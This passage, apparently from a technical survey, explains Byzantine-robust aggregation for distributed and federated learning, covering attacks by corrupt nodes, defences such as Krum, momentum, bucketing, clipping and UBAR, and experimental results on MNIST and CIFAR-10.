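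In any single coordinate, the false value looks ordinary. If the honest values are normally distributed and the false value is one standard deviation from their mean, about one in six honest values lies farther out on the same side, so a trimmed mean discards those first. But the shifts add up across coordinates. If each of d coordinates has standard deviation σ and the attacker shifts each by zσ, the false vector lies zσ√d from the mean, which is 1,000σ for a million parameters and z = 1.

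Krum does not stop this attack, because honest vectors are also far from one another. The squared distance between two honest vectors is typically 2σ²d, and between an honest and a false vector it is typically (1 + z²)σ²d. These distances are equal when z = 1, but the false vectors are identical to one another, so they get the lowest scores and Krum picks one of them.

Baruch and colleagues used 51 nodes and two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Without an attack, their models reached accuracies of 96.1 per cent on MNIST and 59.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. They then corrupted a fifth of the nodes in the CIFAR-10 test and set z = 1. The rules they tried included Bulyan, which uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of vectors and then takes a trimmed mean of the set.

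| Rule at the server | Accuracy lost, as a share of the original 59.6 per cent |
| --- | --- |
| Plain average | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan | 52% |
| Krum | 66% |

Krum lost a third of its accuracy with only 5 per cent of the nodes corrupt. The plain average did best because it dilutes the false vectors. If a fifth of the nodes shift their vectors by 1σ, the average moves by only 0.2σ, whereas Krum can select a vector with the full shift. But a server can't rely on the plain average, because a single node can control it with one large message.

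The same leeway lets an attacker plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a wrong answer. Baruch and colleagues trained models to assign a chosen class to any image with a bright square in one corner. With 24 per cent of the nodes corrupt, the backdoor worked on more than 80 per cent of the marked CIFAR-10 images under each of the three defences. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 52 and 56 per cent, so the server might not have detected the attack.

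### Reversing the direction of progress

In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) argue that the distance between the estimate and the true gradient is the wrong thing to bound. A small step reduces the loss only if the estimate points less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, and when the true gradient is short, even a nearby estimate can point the opposite way. In their example, three honest nodes send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two corrupt nodes send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which is only 0.2 from the honest mean but has the opposite sign, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

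Since the true gradient shrinks during training and the noise does not, the attack becomes easier over time. When the median faces as many corrupt nodes as it can tolerate, Xie and colleagues prove that it can be reversed on average once every coordinate of the true gradient is smaller than

σ/√(m − F − 1).

With 25 nodes, 12 of them corrupt, this threshold is 0.29σ.

Large false values reverse the median most effectively, but Krum is vulnerable to small ones. Suppose six honest nodes send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, and three corrupt nodes send −0.1. Krum outputs −0.1, because the three false values are identical and close to the two smallest honest ones.

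In 2019 tests with 25 nodes on CIFAR-10, the corrupt nodes sent the honest mean multiplied by −ε. With 12 corrupt nodes, training with the median failed whenever ε was positive and stalled even when the corrupt nodes sent zeros. With 11 corrupt nodes, Krum failed at values of ε up to 1 but withstood an ε of 10. Krum had also withstood a very long reversed vector in an earlier test by Blanchard and colleagues. The 2019 tests were harsher than those in *A Little Is Enough* because they gave the attacker almost half of the nodes rather than one-fifth.

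Xie and colleagues also suggest why the median withstood wrong labels in the 2018 experiment by Yin and colleagues. Gradients computed from switched labels probably fall on both sides of the honest ones, so they partly cancel in the median, whereas an effective attacker puts all the false values on one side.

### Why a server needs to remember

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that no rule can solve this problem if it ignores which node sent each message in a round. The proof compares two situations that produce the same messages but have different correct answers.

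Suppose a system has 100 nodes, of which up to 20 may be corrupt. In the first situation, all 100 are honest. In each round, every node's gradient is x − 10 with probability 5 per cent and x otherwise. The expected gradient is x − 0.5, so the best x is 0.5.

In the second situation, 80 honest nodes always send x, so the best x is 0. The other 20 are corrupt. In each round, the corrupt nodes randomly draw the number of nodes, out of 100, that would have sent x − 10 in the first situation. That many corrupt nodes send x − 10, and the rest send x. The number is usually around 5 and almost never above 20, so the corrupt nodes can nearly always imitate the first situation perfectly. A server that ignores who sent which message must produce the same output in both situations. In one of them, its output is at least 0.25 from the best x, however long training lasts.

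A server with records could tell the two situations apart. After 100 rounds in the first, every node has sent x − 10 about five times. In the second, the corrupt nodes have sent it about 25 times each and the others never. In general, the loss of a server without memory stays above the minimum by an amount of order

ασ²/λ,

where σ² is the variance of an honest gradient and λ the least curvature of the loss. Because the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median all ignore past rounds, the result applies to all of them.

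Memory helps only if the same nodes stay corrupt. If an attacker could control a different set of nodes in each round, as in the tests by Xie and colleagues, a node's earlier messages would not help in judging its current one, and the same lower bound would apply to every method.

### Momentum

The server does not have to keep the records itself. In the remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose, each honest node keeps a running average vᵢ of its own gradients gᵢ, called momentum, and sends that instead of its latest gradient:

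vᵢ ← βvᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ.

The coefficient β lies between 0 and 1, and vᵢ averages roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients. Random errors in different rounds partly cancel, but a shift that a corrupt node adds in every round does not. If the true gradient stays constant and each gradient has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in vᵢ eventually has standard deviation σ√((1 − β)/(1 + β)).

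| β | Honest spread after averaging | A constant shift of 1σ, measured in honest spreads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00σ | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.23σ | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.07σ | 14.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.02σ | 44.7 |

At β = 0.99, a shift that used to look ordinary is 14 standard deviations from the mean, and any reasonable rule rejects it. The attacker can shrink the shift to fit within the new spread, but it then does only about a fourteenth as much damage per round.

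The price is that vᵢ contains old gradients, computed at earlier values of x. A larger β brings the honest nodes' vectors closer together but moves their average away from the current gradient, so β has to rise as the step size falls. With a suitable choice of both, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that after T rounds the average squared length of the true gradient is at most of order

σ · √((1/m + α)/T).

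The error falls towards zero, which no method without memory can guarantee. Corruption still slows training down. With 100 nodes, 10 of them corrupt, 1/m + α is 0.11, compared with 0.01 if none were corrupt, so reaching a given accuracy takes about 11 times as many rounds.

Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with centred clipping, a rule they introduced. The server starts from its previous estimate, v, and computes the difference between each received vector and v. It shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ, then adds the average of all the differences to v. Each corrupt node can therefore move the estimate by at most τ/m, where m is the number of nodes. The proof holds when up to about a tenth of the nodes are corrupt.

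Two years later, in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues extended the guarantee to any share of corrupt nodes below one half. Their theorem applies to six rules, including the median, the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum. It requires only that the distance between a rule's output and the average of the honest nodes' vectors be at most a fixed multiple of the largest distance between any two of those vectors. Momentum makes that largest distance shrink during training.

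They tested these rules with five corrupt nodes, out of 15 on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10, against both attacks of 2019 and two simpler ones. With momentum at β = 0.99, each of the six rules reached about the same accuracy as training without corruption. Without momentum, the small-shift attack in particular could still do serious damage. Momentum was not enough on its own, since CIFAR-10 training did equally badly with and without it under a rule that discards only the longest vectors. A β of 0.99 protected centred clipping against the small shift but made it perform much worse against switched labels.

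### Different data, and no way to tell

All these momentum results assume that the honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution. If their distributions differ, each node's running average approaches the gradient of its own local loss, and averaging for longer does not remove the differences between nodes.

Some rules fail on data that differ between nodes even without an attacker. If 11 honest nodes hold −1 and 10 hold 1, their mean is close to zero but their median is −1. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) exploited this weakness with an attack in which all corrupt nodes copy one honest node's messages. Every message is then a genuine gradient, so no test of a single message can reject it, but the copied node's data count several times.

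Heterogeneity does some damage under any rule, again because two different situations can produce identical messages. Suppose a share α of the nodes act as if they had the loss ½(x − a)², and the others have the loss ½x².

- If all the nodes are honest, the best x is αa.
- If the share α is corrupt and only pretends to have that loss, the best x is 0.

The server must give the same output in both cases, so in one of them it misses the best x by at least αa/2. For these losses, the gradient at the output is exactly as long as the miss. When all the nodes are honest, their heterogeneity is ζ² = α(1 − α)a². Substituting for a² gives

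‖∇f_H(x)‖² ≥ α²a²/4 = αζ²/(4(1 − α)) ≥ αζ²/4.

If 10 of 100 nodes appear to prefer a = 10, the best x is 1 if those nodes are honest and 0 if they are corrupt, and ζ² is 9. Any output is at least 0.5 away from one of these two answers, which gives the squared error of 0.25 in the formula.

Sundaram and Gharesifard had used nearly the same pair of situations in 2016, but only for algorithms that always stay within the range of the honest minimisers. This version covers every algorithm and doesn't depend on the number of rounds, the batch size or the server's memory. The error grows with the corrupt share times ζ², and no rule can reduce it below this limit.

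### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues mix the messages before aggregation. In their method, bucketing, the server randomly divides the received vectors into groups of s, averages each group, and applies an ordinary robust rule to the averages. Since each average combines several nodes' data, the expected squared distance between two uncorrupted averages is smaller by a factor of s.

But one corrupt node corrupts the average of its bucket, so the corrupt share can also grow by up to a factor of s. With 25 nodes, five of them corrupt, buckets of two produce 13 averages, of which at most five are corrupt. Buckets of three produce nine averages, and five corrupt ones would be a majority.

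In two experiments on MNIST, the nodes held different mixtures of digits. The first had 20 nodes, all honest, and some digits were much rarer than others. The second had 25 nodes, five of which copied an honest node. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with s = 2 for bucketing.

| Rule | No corrupt nodes | Same, with bucketing | Five copying nodes | Same, with bucketing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
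| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median in each coordinate | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

When the researchers gave all nodes similar data, every rule scored above 90 per cent against the copying attack. The losses in the third column therefore come mostly from differences between the nodes' data. Bucketing recovers much of the lost accuracy but leaves Krum at 53 per cent, far below the plain average. The plain average does well here only because copies of an honest gradient do it little harm.

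For a robust rule combined with momentum, Karimireddy and colleagues prove an error of order αζ² plus terms that vanish over time, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. They also prove an exception. If the honest nodes' gradients differ by at most a multiple of the average gradient,

(1/|H|) · Σ ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f_H(x)‖² ≤ B²‖∇f_H(x)‖², summed over i in H,

the differences disappear at the optimum, where the average gradient is zero. If B² is small enough relative to 1/α, training can then reach the exact optimum. The condition means that a single x minimises all the honest losses, a form of the redundancy that Gupta and Vaidya had studied. Very large models may come close to it because they have enough parameters to fit every node's data at once.

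### Nearest-neighbour mixing

The guarantee for bucketing holds only on average over the random groupings, and an unlucky grouping can leave the server with a poor estimate. *Fixing by Mixing* replaces the random groups with a fixed procedure, nearest-neighbour mixing:

1. For each received vector, the server finds the m − F vectors nearest to it, counting the vector itself.
2. It replaces the vector with their average.
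3. It applies an ordinary robust rule to the m averages.

The server example has seven gradients. Those from the honest nodes A to E average (3, 3), and the other two come from the corrupt nodes P and Q. With F = 2, each gradient becomes the average of five gradients.

| Node | Before mixing | After mixing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 1) | (3.2, 2) |
| B | (1, 3) | (3, 3) |
| C | (3, 2) | (3, 3) |
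| D | (4, 4) | (3, 3) |
| E | (6, 5) | (4.2, 2.8) |
| P | (7, 0) | (4.2, 2.4) |
| Q | (27, −15) | (9.4, −0.8) |

For each of B, C and D, the five nearest vectors are the honest ones, so all three become the honest average, (3, 3). The averages for A and E include P, but it shifts them only slightly. The mean squared distance of the five honest nodes' vectors from (3, 3) falls from 5.6 to 0.5. The coordinate-wise median is now (3.2, 2.8), which is 0.28 from the honest average instead of 1.41. Krum's output, which was 1 away from the honest average before, is now exactly (3, 3).

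The theory measures a rule by κ, the largest possible ratio of its squared error to the honest vectors' mean squared distance from their average. No rule can have a κ below

F/(m − 2F).

With 1,000 nodes and F = 100, this limit is 0.125, while the guarantee for the Krum variant mentioned earlier has a κ of 6.75. The trimmed mean comes close to the limit when F is a small share of m. For Krum, the median and the geometric median, κ stays above a constant even when almost no nodes are corrupt. Mixing first lowers κ to the order of F/m for all of them.

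This improvement also applies to the trained model. When the nodes compute exact gradients, robust gradient descent with a suitable step size ends with a squared gradient of at most 4κζ², plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. With mixing, the first term is of order αζ², which matches the lower bound, and the guarantee holds for any share of corrupt nodes below one half. In practice, the nodes use random batches and momentum, and the first term then matches the lower bound on average over the batches. In the paper's tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this combination clearly outperformed the earlier methods, including bucketing. It requires more computation because the server must compare every pair of vectors.

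### When less than half is too much

Bounds of this kind are useful only if ζ² is finite. In simple linear regression, it often isn't. If one honest node has the loss ½x² and another has x², their gradients are x and 2x, and the difference grows without limit as x does. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore allow the heterogeneity to be as large as

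ζ² + B²‖∇f_H(x)‖².

They show that the breakdown point is below one half under this more realistic assumption, and they prove matching lower and upper bounds on the error.

Corrupt nodes can do unlimited harm even when they make up fewer than half of the total. Suppose there are eight nodes, of which two may be corrupt. Four honest nodes have flat losses, two nodes have steep losses that are lowest at 0, and the other two have equally steep losses that are lowest at 100. One of the two pairs may be corrupt, and the server cannot tell which. If the pair at 100 is corrupt, the best x is 0, and if the pair at 0 is corrupt, the best x is 100. Replacing 100 with a larger number makes the unavoidable error as large as the attacker likes.

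In both cases, the six honest nodes satisfy the assumption with ζ² = 0 and B² = 2. If the pair's gradient is u, the honest average is u/3 and the mean squared distance from it is 2u²/9, exactly twice the square of the average. The same construction defeats every method once

α ≥ 1/(2 + B²).

This limit is the familiar one half when B = 0, one quarter when B² = 2, and one tenth when B² = 8. A designer who knows only that fewer than half the nodes are corrupt therefore cannot conclude that training is safe.

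### Clipping before aggregation

Centred clipping did well in the bucketing experiments, but it requires choosing a radius τ. A large radius gives corrupt nodes too much influence, and a small one shortens honest vectors. The right value changes during training as gradients become shorter. Karimireddy and colleagues set τ with a simple formula and called choosing it automatically an important open question.

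*Adaptive clipping* sets the length limit in each round from the received gradients, and *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) applies it to training with a server. In a simple version, the server shortens at least F of the longest gradients to the length of the longest remaining one, without changing their directions. No gradient is then longer than the longest honest gradient was originally, because at least one honest gradient was originally as long as the limit or longer.

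Among the seven gradients above, the two longest are Q, with length 30.9, and E, with length 7.8. The next longest is P, with length 7, so the server shortens Q and E to 7. E loses a tenth of its length, whereas a filter that wrongly flagged E as corrupt would discard it. Even if the server then took a plain average, it would get about (3.93, 1.58), which is 1.7 from the honest average instead of 5.

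Clipping controls only a vector's length, though. The small reversed vector that defeated Krum is shorter than the honest average, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The server still needs a robust rule after clipping. The lower bound of order αζ² also still applies, because the corrupt nodes in its proof can send gradients of ordinary length.

### Poisoned data and false messages

In the two situations behind the αζ² bound, the corrupt nodes follow the algorithm but use a loss of their choice. An attacker who can only poison a node's data therefore causes the same unavoidable optimisation error as a Byzantine node, provided the attacker can find data that produce that loss.

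It is weaker for generalisation, according to *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*. The analysis concerns uniform stability, the most that the loss on any example can change when someone replaces one training example. A stable algorithm performs about as well on new data as on its training data. The server uses an averaging rule designed to limit the variance of the selected gradients in every direction. For convex losses with slopes of at most C, step size γ and n examples per node, poisoning leaves the change after T rounds at no more than

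2γC²T · (F/(m − F) + 1/((m − F)n)).

A matching lower bound shows that this result is tight. With 100 nodes, 10 of them poisoned, and 1,000 examples per node, the first term in the brackets is 0.11 and the second is 0.00001, so nearly all the instability allowed by the bound comes from the poisoned nodes.

The proof does not work for Byzantine nodes. A poisoned node still sends the gradient of a real loss, and this gradient has length at most C and changes only slightly when x changes slightly. If two training runs differ in one example, their models start out close together and the poisoned gradients in the two runs remain similar. A Byzantine node could send very different messages in the two runs and drive the models apart.

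An attacker who can change only labels is more restricted still. In a standard classifier, replacing the correct label with any wrong one changes the gradient with respect to the model's output scores by a vector of length √2. If every poisoned gradient is within a distance A of the honest average, a plain average differs from the honest average by at most αA. The best guarantee against arbitrary messages is of order √α · ζ. With a tenth of the nodes poisoned, these bounds are 0.1A and about 0.32ζ, so leaving constants aside, the plain average has the better guarantee when A is less than about three times ζ.

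*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, published in January 2026, studies the same kind of averaging without a server. According to its title, the weighted mean is robust to label poisoning whatever the shape of the network. The weighted mean still has no defence against Byzantine nodes, so a designer who relies on it has to be sure that the attacker can alter only the labels.

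## Moving the server's defences onto a network, 2018 to 2026

On a network, the simplest defence is for every honest node to apply one of the server's rules to its neighbours' messages. These messages are usually whole models instead of gradients computed at a shared x.

Plain averaging is no safer on a network than at a server, because a corrupt node can alter models far beyond its neighbours. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that a single corrupt node can add any vector v to the model of a node several links away. Each node along the path averages its own model with its neighbours' models, which divides the change by the number of models averaged. The corrupt node therefore multiplies v by all of those numbers first. If the target is three links away, and it and the two nodes in between have 12 neighbours each, each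 of them averages 13 models. The corrupt node adds 13³ · v, or 2,197v, to its own model, and the change reaches the target three rounds later as v.

### Trimming each coordinate among neighbours

*BRIDGE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2019) extends Sundaram and Gharesifard's local filtering from one parameter to many. An honest node trims the received values in each coordinate separately, as in plain agreement, and averages the rest with its own. It then takes a gradient step, using the gradient at the model it held at the start of the round.

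ByRDiE, an earlier method by the same two researchers, also trims the values each node receives from its neighbours, but it updates only one parameter per exchange. For a model with 784 parameters, one for each pixel of a small image, ByRDiE therefore takes 784 exchanges to update every parameter once, while BRIDGE takes one.

Here F bounds the number of corrupt nodes in the whole network. The network must also satisfy much the same condition as for plain agreement, which is that a source of at least F + 1 nodes must remain no matter what trimming deletes. Yang and Bajwa know of no efficient way to check this condition, but they observe that random networks often satisfy it when every node has more than 2F neighbours.

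The theorem for BRIDGE assumes strongly convex losses and nodes that all draw their data from one distribution. Under these assumptions, the honest nodes' models converge to one another and approach the best x for that distribution as the number of examples per node grows. Filtering gives honest nodes unequal influence, which kept earlier methods from reaching the honest optimum. This does less harm when there is a single distribution, because every weighted average of the honest losses approximates the same expected loss.

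Unequal influence still makes the result noisier. If qᵢ is honest node i's share of the influence on a coordinate and each node has n examples, the error in the gradient is of order

√(Σ qᵢ²/n), summed over i in H.

With 100 nodes and 600 examples on each, the error is about 0.004 if all nodes have equal influence and 0.041 if one node has all of it. In the second case, the nodes together would learn no more than one could alone. If 11 nodes shared the influence equally, the error would be 0.012. The theorem does not determine where in this range a particular network falls.

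In tests from 2019, the result was near the good end of the range. Yang and Bajwa trained a linear classifier on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, divided equally among 100 nodes. They linked each pair of nodes with probability one half and had ten corrupt nodes broadcast random vectors. A second test trained a small neural network on ten nodes, one of them corrupt, with 500 images each. The neural network's loss is not convex, so the theorem does not cover it. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

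| Training | 100 nodes, linear classifier | 10 nodes, neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging, no corrupt nodes | 89.8 | 96.2 |
| One node alone | 84.3 | 92.3 |
| Plain averaging, a tenth corrupt | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| ByRDiE, a tenth corrupt | 89.2 | not tested |
| BRIDGE, a tenth corrupt | 89.3 | 95.8 |

The comparison with a node that trains alone matters on a network, because any node can protect itself by ignoring its neighbours. BRIDGE kept about nine tenths of the gain from cooperation. But the corrupt nodes sent random vectors, which are easy to filter out, and every node's data came from the same distribution.

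### Testing a received model at home

A node on a network has two things that a server usually lacks. It has a model of its own, which no neighbour can overwrite, and it has data. Guo and colleagues use both in a rule called UBAR, first published under the name MOZI. Each node needs an estimate ρ of the share of its neighbours that are honest. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It measures the distance from its own model to each received model and keeps the nearest share ρ of them.
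2. It computes the loss of each remaining model on its current batch of data and keeps those that do at least as well as its own. If none does, it keeps the one with the lowest loss.
3. It averages the models it has kept, mixes the result with its own model in a fixed proportion, and takes a gradient step.

Suppose a node has the loss ½(x − 4)² and its current model is 6. Its four neighbours send 5, 7, 3 and 20, and ρ is ¾. The distance test removes 20. The node's current model has a loss of 2, and 5, 7 and 3 have losses of 0.5, 4.5 and 0.5, so the loss test removes 7. The node averages 5 and 3 to get 4, and if it mixes this equally with its own model, it moves to 5 before the gradient step.

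The first test needs little computation and removes crude attacks, but small, carefully chosen changes get past any distance test. The second can catch those changes, because a model that is close to a good one may still perform badly, but the node must run every candidate on real data. Neither test relies on a vote among the neighbours, so neither requires an honest majority.

Guo and colleagues tested UBAR on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 30 honest nodes, linking each pair with probability 0.4. They added enough corrupt nodes to make up 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the total, and recorded the accuracy of the worst honest node. For comparison, they ran BRIDGE and applied Krum, the coordinate-wise median and Bulyan to the models each node received. The corrupt nodes sent random vectors, models with reversed signs, or models from a 2018 attack designed to pass distance tests.

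UBAR performed as well as training without corruption in every case. When half of the nodes were corrupt, all the other rules failed against both the reversed signs and the 2018 attack. On CIFAR-10, the 2018 attack defeated the median and BRIDGE with only 10 per cent of the nodes corrupt.

No server rule has a guarantee when 50 per cent of nodes are corrupt, so the failures at that level are not very informative. The failures at 10 per cent are more so. The median also failed on both image collections in a network of 50 nodes with no corrupt nodes, and Krum and BRIDGE did badly on CIFAR-10. The experiments did not include the small shift from *A Little Is Enough*, which was already known and would have been a harder test of UBAR's loss comparison.

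UBAR is also fast. A node compares each neighbour's model only with its own, while Krum and Bulyan compare the neighbours' models with one another. Combining the models took 0.55 seconds per round with UBAR, 4.36 with Krum and 16.22 with Bulyan.

The weak points are ρ and the data. Guo and colleagues suggest that a node that knows nothing about ρ should assume it has only one honest neighbour, and so keep only the model nearest its own. A corrupt neighbour that knows the node's model can send back a copy of it. The node then keeps that copy and learns nothing from its neighbours.

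The data test assumes that all nodes draw from the same distribution, and Guo and colleagues leave other cases to future work. Suppose that a node with the loss ½x² has reached 0, while the best model for the rest of the network is 4. On the node's own data, 0 has zero loss and every other model has a higher loss, so honest neighbours' models fail the test just as corrupt ones do. BALANCE, which Fang and colleagues published in 2024, also uses the node's own model as a reference and filters out received models that are too different from it. Such a rule needs no test data, but it still depends on honest models staying close together.

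### Letting every node hear every other

When every node is linked to every other, most of a node's neighbours can be corrupt only if most of the network is, and each node receives as many messages as a server would. The only remaining difference from training with a server is that a corrupt node can send different vectors to different nodes.

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues studied this setting in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (2021), for nodes with different data and messages that may arrive arbitrarily late. They prove that training is then equivalent to a problem they call averaging agreement, in which the honest nodes must end up close to one another and to the average of their starting vectors. This condition replaces the convex hull requirement that made the required number of nodes grow with the number of parameters.

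One of the two solutions uses Byzantine broadcast followed by a coordinate-wise trimmed mean, and needs at least 3F + 1 nodes. The other averages the group of received vectors that lie closest together. It needs at least 6F + 1 nodes, but its result is closer to the honest average.

Nearest-neighbour averaging, which Farhadkhani and colleagues proposed in 2023, is simpler. Each of the m nodes takes a gradient step with momentum, sends its model to all the others, and averages its own model with the m − F − 1 others nearest to it.

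The seven vectors from the server example can serve as the models of seven fully connected nodes, with F = 2. If the corrupt nodes P and Q send the same vectors to everyone, nearest-neighbour mixing gives the honest nodes the same results as it did at the server. The mean squared distance of their models from the honest average, (3, 3), falls from 5.6 to 0.5 in one round.

Now suppose that P and Q instead send each honest node a copy of that node's own model. Node A averages its own model and the two copies, all at (1, 1), with the models of B and C, its nearest honest neighbours, and moves only to (1.4, 1.6). Node E moves only from (6, 5) to (5, 4.2). After the round, the mean squared distance is still about 3. No honest node can see that the others received different models from P and Q.

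A broadcast protocol would prevent this attack, because P and Q would each have to send the same vector to every recipient. Such protocols are hard to run on an incomplete network. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, point out that digital signatures would require each node to have an identity known to all the others, and that communication would grow with the square of the number of nodes.

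Even without broadcast, a complete network of 1,000 nodes needs 999,000 transfers of a whole model each round, compared with 10,000 if each node had ten neighbours. If the nodes are sensors with a short radio range, most of the links in a complete network cannot exist.

### Training in turn around a ring

The 2026 ring design in *FedSharp* sits between a complete network and a sparse one. The nodes form a ring and train one after another, and each sends its new model to the next 2F nodes. In the experiments there were 100 nodes, 33 of them corrupt, so every node stored the latest models of the 66 nodes before it. At least 33 of these had to be honest, wherever the corrupt nodes were. When its turn comes, an honest node does the following:

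1. It takes the coordinate-wise median of the stored models and computes how far each model deviates from it.
2. It discards any model whose largest deviation in a single coordinate is more than about 12 times its typical deviation.
3. It computes the loss of each remaining model on a batch of its own data and keeps the F with the lowest loss.
4. It averages these and trains the result for five gradient steps, with a penalty that keeps the model near the average.

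The second step responds to the attack that adds a large shift to a single parameter. Such a shift may hardly change the loss, so the loss test alone could miss it. Honest deviations and random noise are spread over all parameters. In the MNIST model, which has about 90,000 parameters, a deviation confined to one of them is 300 times the typical deviation.

Averaging 33 models is instead meant to reduce the noise that the radio channel adds to every copy. An older ring method, Basil, keeps only the model with the lowest loss, so noise builds up over many hops. A corrupt node can exploit this by sending the mean of the honest models with one parameter changed. Because that mean contains less noise than any one honest model, the altered version often has the lowest loss.

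On MNIST, *FedSharp* reports accuracies of 93.5 to 94.9 per cent, against 29.4 to 38.1 per cent for Basil. On CIFAR-10, the ranges are 32.8 to 48.8 and 10.0 to 30.5 per cent. Corrupt nodes explain little of this gap. When they sent random vectors, Basil rejected all of these vectors, and it deteriorated in much the same way with no corrupt nodes present. Comparing the new method with Basil on a noiseless channel is a better test of robustness. On MNIST, the new method came within 1.3 percentage points of Basil's accuracy there against random vectors and exceeded it against the shifted parameter.

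When the nodes had different data, the advantage on CIFAR-10 was smaller. Against the shifted-parameter attack, the new method reached 33.0 per cent, and a version of Basil in which nodes share 5 per cent of their data reached 31.6 per cent. *FedSharp* warns that a single run cannot establish such a small difference.

The corrupt nodes' positions also matter. The experiments placed them at random, so a typical honest node had about 22 corrupt models among its 66, and almost never more than 30. An attacker who could choose positions might put all 33 corrupt nodes among the 66 that precede one honest node. The median in that node's first step would then lack an honest majority. Storing one more model would restore the majority, as *FedSharp* notes, but the experiments did not test the worst placement. Every node in this design also receives models from two thirds of the others, so the network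 is far denser than the sparse ones that trimming with local information was meant for.

### Local majorities and local noise

On sparse networks, even random placement of corrupt nodes can defeat a rule that relies on a majority. If 200 of 1,000 nodes are corrupt, a server using the median easily tolerates the 20 per cent corruption. But if every node instead relies on ten neighbours chosen at random, about five of the 800 honest nodes have six or more corrupt neighbours. If these nodes use the median, they adopt whatever model their corrupt neighbours choose and, though honest themselves, pass it on.

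BRIDGE rules this out by assuming that F is at least the number of corrupt nodes in the whole network. In this example F would be 200, and every node would need at least 401 neighbours. A designer could instead set F to a smaller limit for each neighbourhood, but the guarantee would then fail if any neighbourhood contained more than F corrupt nodes.

He and colleagues tested how much damage one such neighbourhood can do. Five honest nodes with data from the same distribution formed a ring, and each had two corrupt neighbours besides its two honest ones. Counting the node's own model, honest models outnumbered corrupt ones three to two at every honest node. The trimmed mean and the geometric median withstood the attack in some cases. When one honest node was given a third corrupt neighbour, both rules failed every time, and training broke down around the whole ring.

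In that test, the corrupt nodes sent each neighbour a message designed for it alone. If a node's honest neighbours would pull it in one direction, its corrupt neighbours sent a model on the opposite side. On the ring of four, D kept A and C apart in the same way by sending 12 to A and −4 to C.

These pushes cancel across the honest nodes when the weights are symmetric, so the nodes' average stays correct but they fail to agree. He and colleagues note that the attack would have no effect at a server, which needs only the average. It works on a network because no honest node sees both messages.

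Small neighbourhoods also make every estimate noisier. If one honest vector differs from the true value by about σ, the average of 1,000 vectors is off by about 0.03σ and the average of ten by 0.32σ. Plain gossip removes this extra error over many rounds, as information from distant nodes arrives. Filtering blocks some of that information, and the error term for BRIDGE shows that it can block nearly all of it.

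Rules that judge vectors by comparing them with one another also need many messages to tolerate a few corrupt ones. With ten messages, Krum can tolerate at most three corrupt ones. In the version of Bulyan that Guo and colleagues tested, a node averages only |Nᵢ| − 4F values in each coordinate, where |Nᵢ| is the number of neighbours and F is the number of corrupt neighbours to be tolerated. With ten neighbours and F = 2, that leaves two values.

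### Two groups joined by one link

The clearest demonstration of the drawbacks of moving the defences onto a network involved no attacker. He and colleagues built a network of two groups, A and B, with ten honest nodes in each. Every node was linked to all the others in its group, and a single link joined the two groups. The nodes in A held images of the digits 0 to 4, and those in B held the digits 5 to 9. After 900 rounds, they averaged the models in group A and tested the averaged model on all ten digits.

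With the trimmed mean, the geometric median or UBAR, accuracy stopped at about 50 per cent, as expected from a model that has learned only half the digits. Plain gossip did much better. Every method did well when both groups held all ten digits, so the poor results came from the combination of different data and a single link.

The node in A at the end of the link receives nine models from its own group and one from B. The model from B was trained on other digits, so it is both far from the rest and outnumbered, which these rules treat as signs of corruption. If the nodes in A are at 0 and the model from B is at 10, the median is 0. The geometric median is also 0, since ten of the eleven models, including the node's own, are at 0. A trimmed mean that discards at least one value from each end discards the 10. UBAR can reject the model from B either for its distance or for its poor performance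 on the digits 0 to 4.

Plain gossip gives the link a weight of 1/11. This moves the node at 0 only to 0.9 in one round, but the link has an effect in every round, and the change spreads through the group. A robust rule gives the link zero weight every time, so no change builds up. The two complete groups of Zhang, Fata and Sundaram froze for the same reason, even though each node had a link to the other group.

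He and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was bucketing, in which each node grouped the models it received into pairs. This took the trimmed mean above 50 per cent, though not to the level of plain gossip. It raised the geometric median by only one point and made almost no difference to UBAR. The second was to add another link between the groups, at a random place. Plain gossip became faster, but the three robust rules stayed at 50 per cent because each linking node still received most of its models from its own group. With both remedies together, all three rules exceeded 50 per cent.

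Server rules can still work well on some networks. He and colleagues also tested two better-connected networks, with nine and ten honest nodes, two corrupt nodes and different data on each node. The geometric median did very well on these.

Discarding the lone model can be the right choice. If the node at the far end of the link were corrupt, using its model would let the attacker influence group A. He and colleagues prove that on some networks of this shape, no method can tell whether that node is honest or corrupt.

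### Models that drift apart

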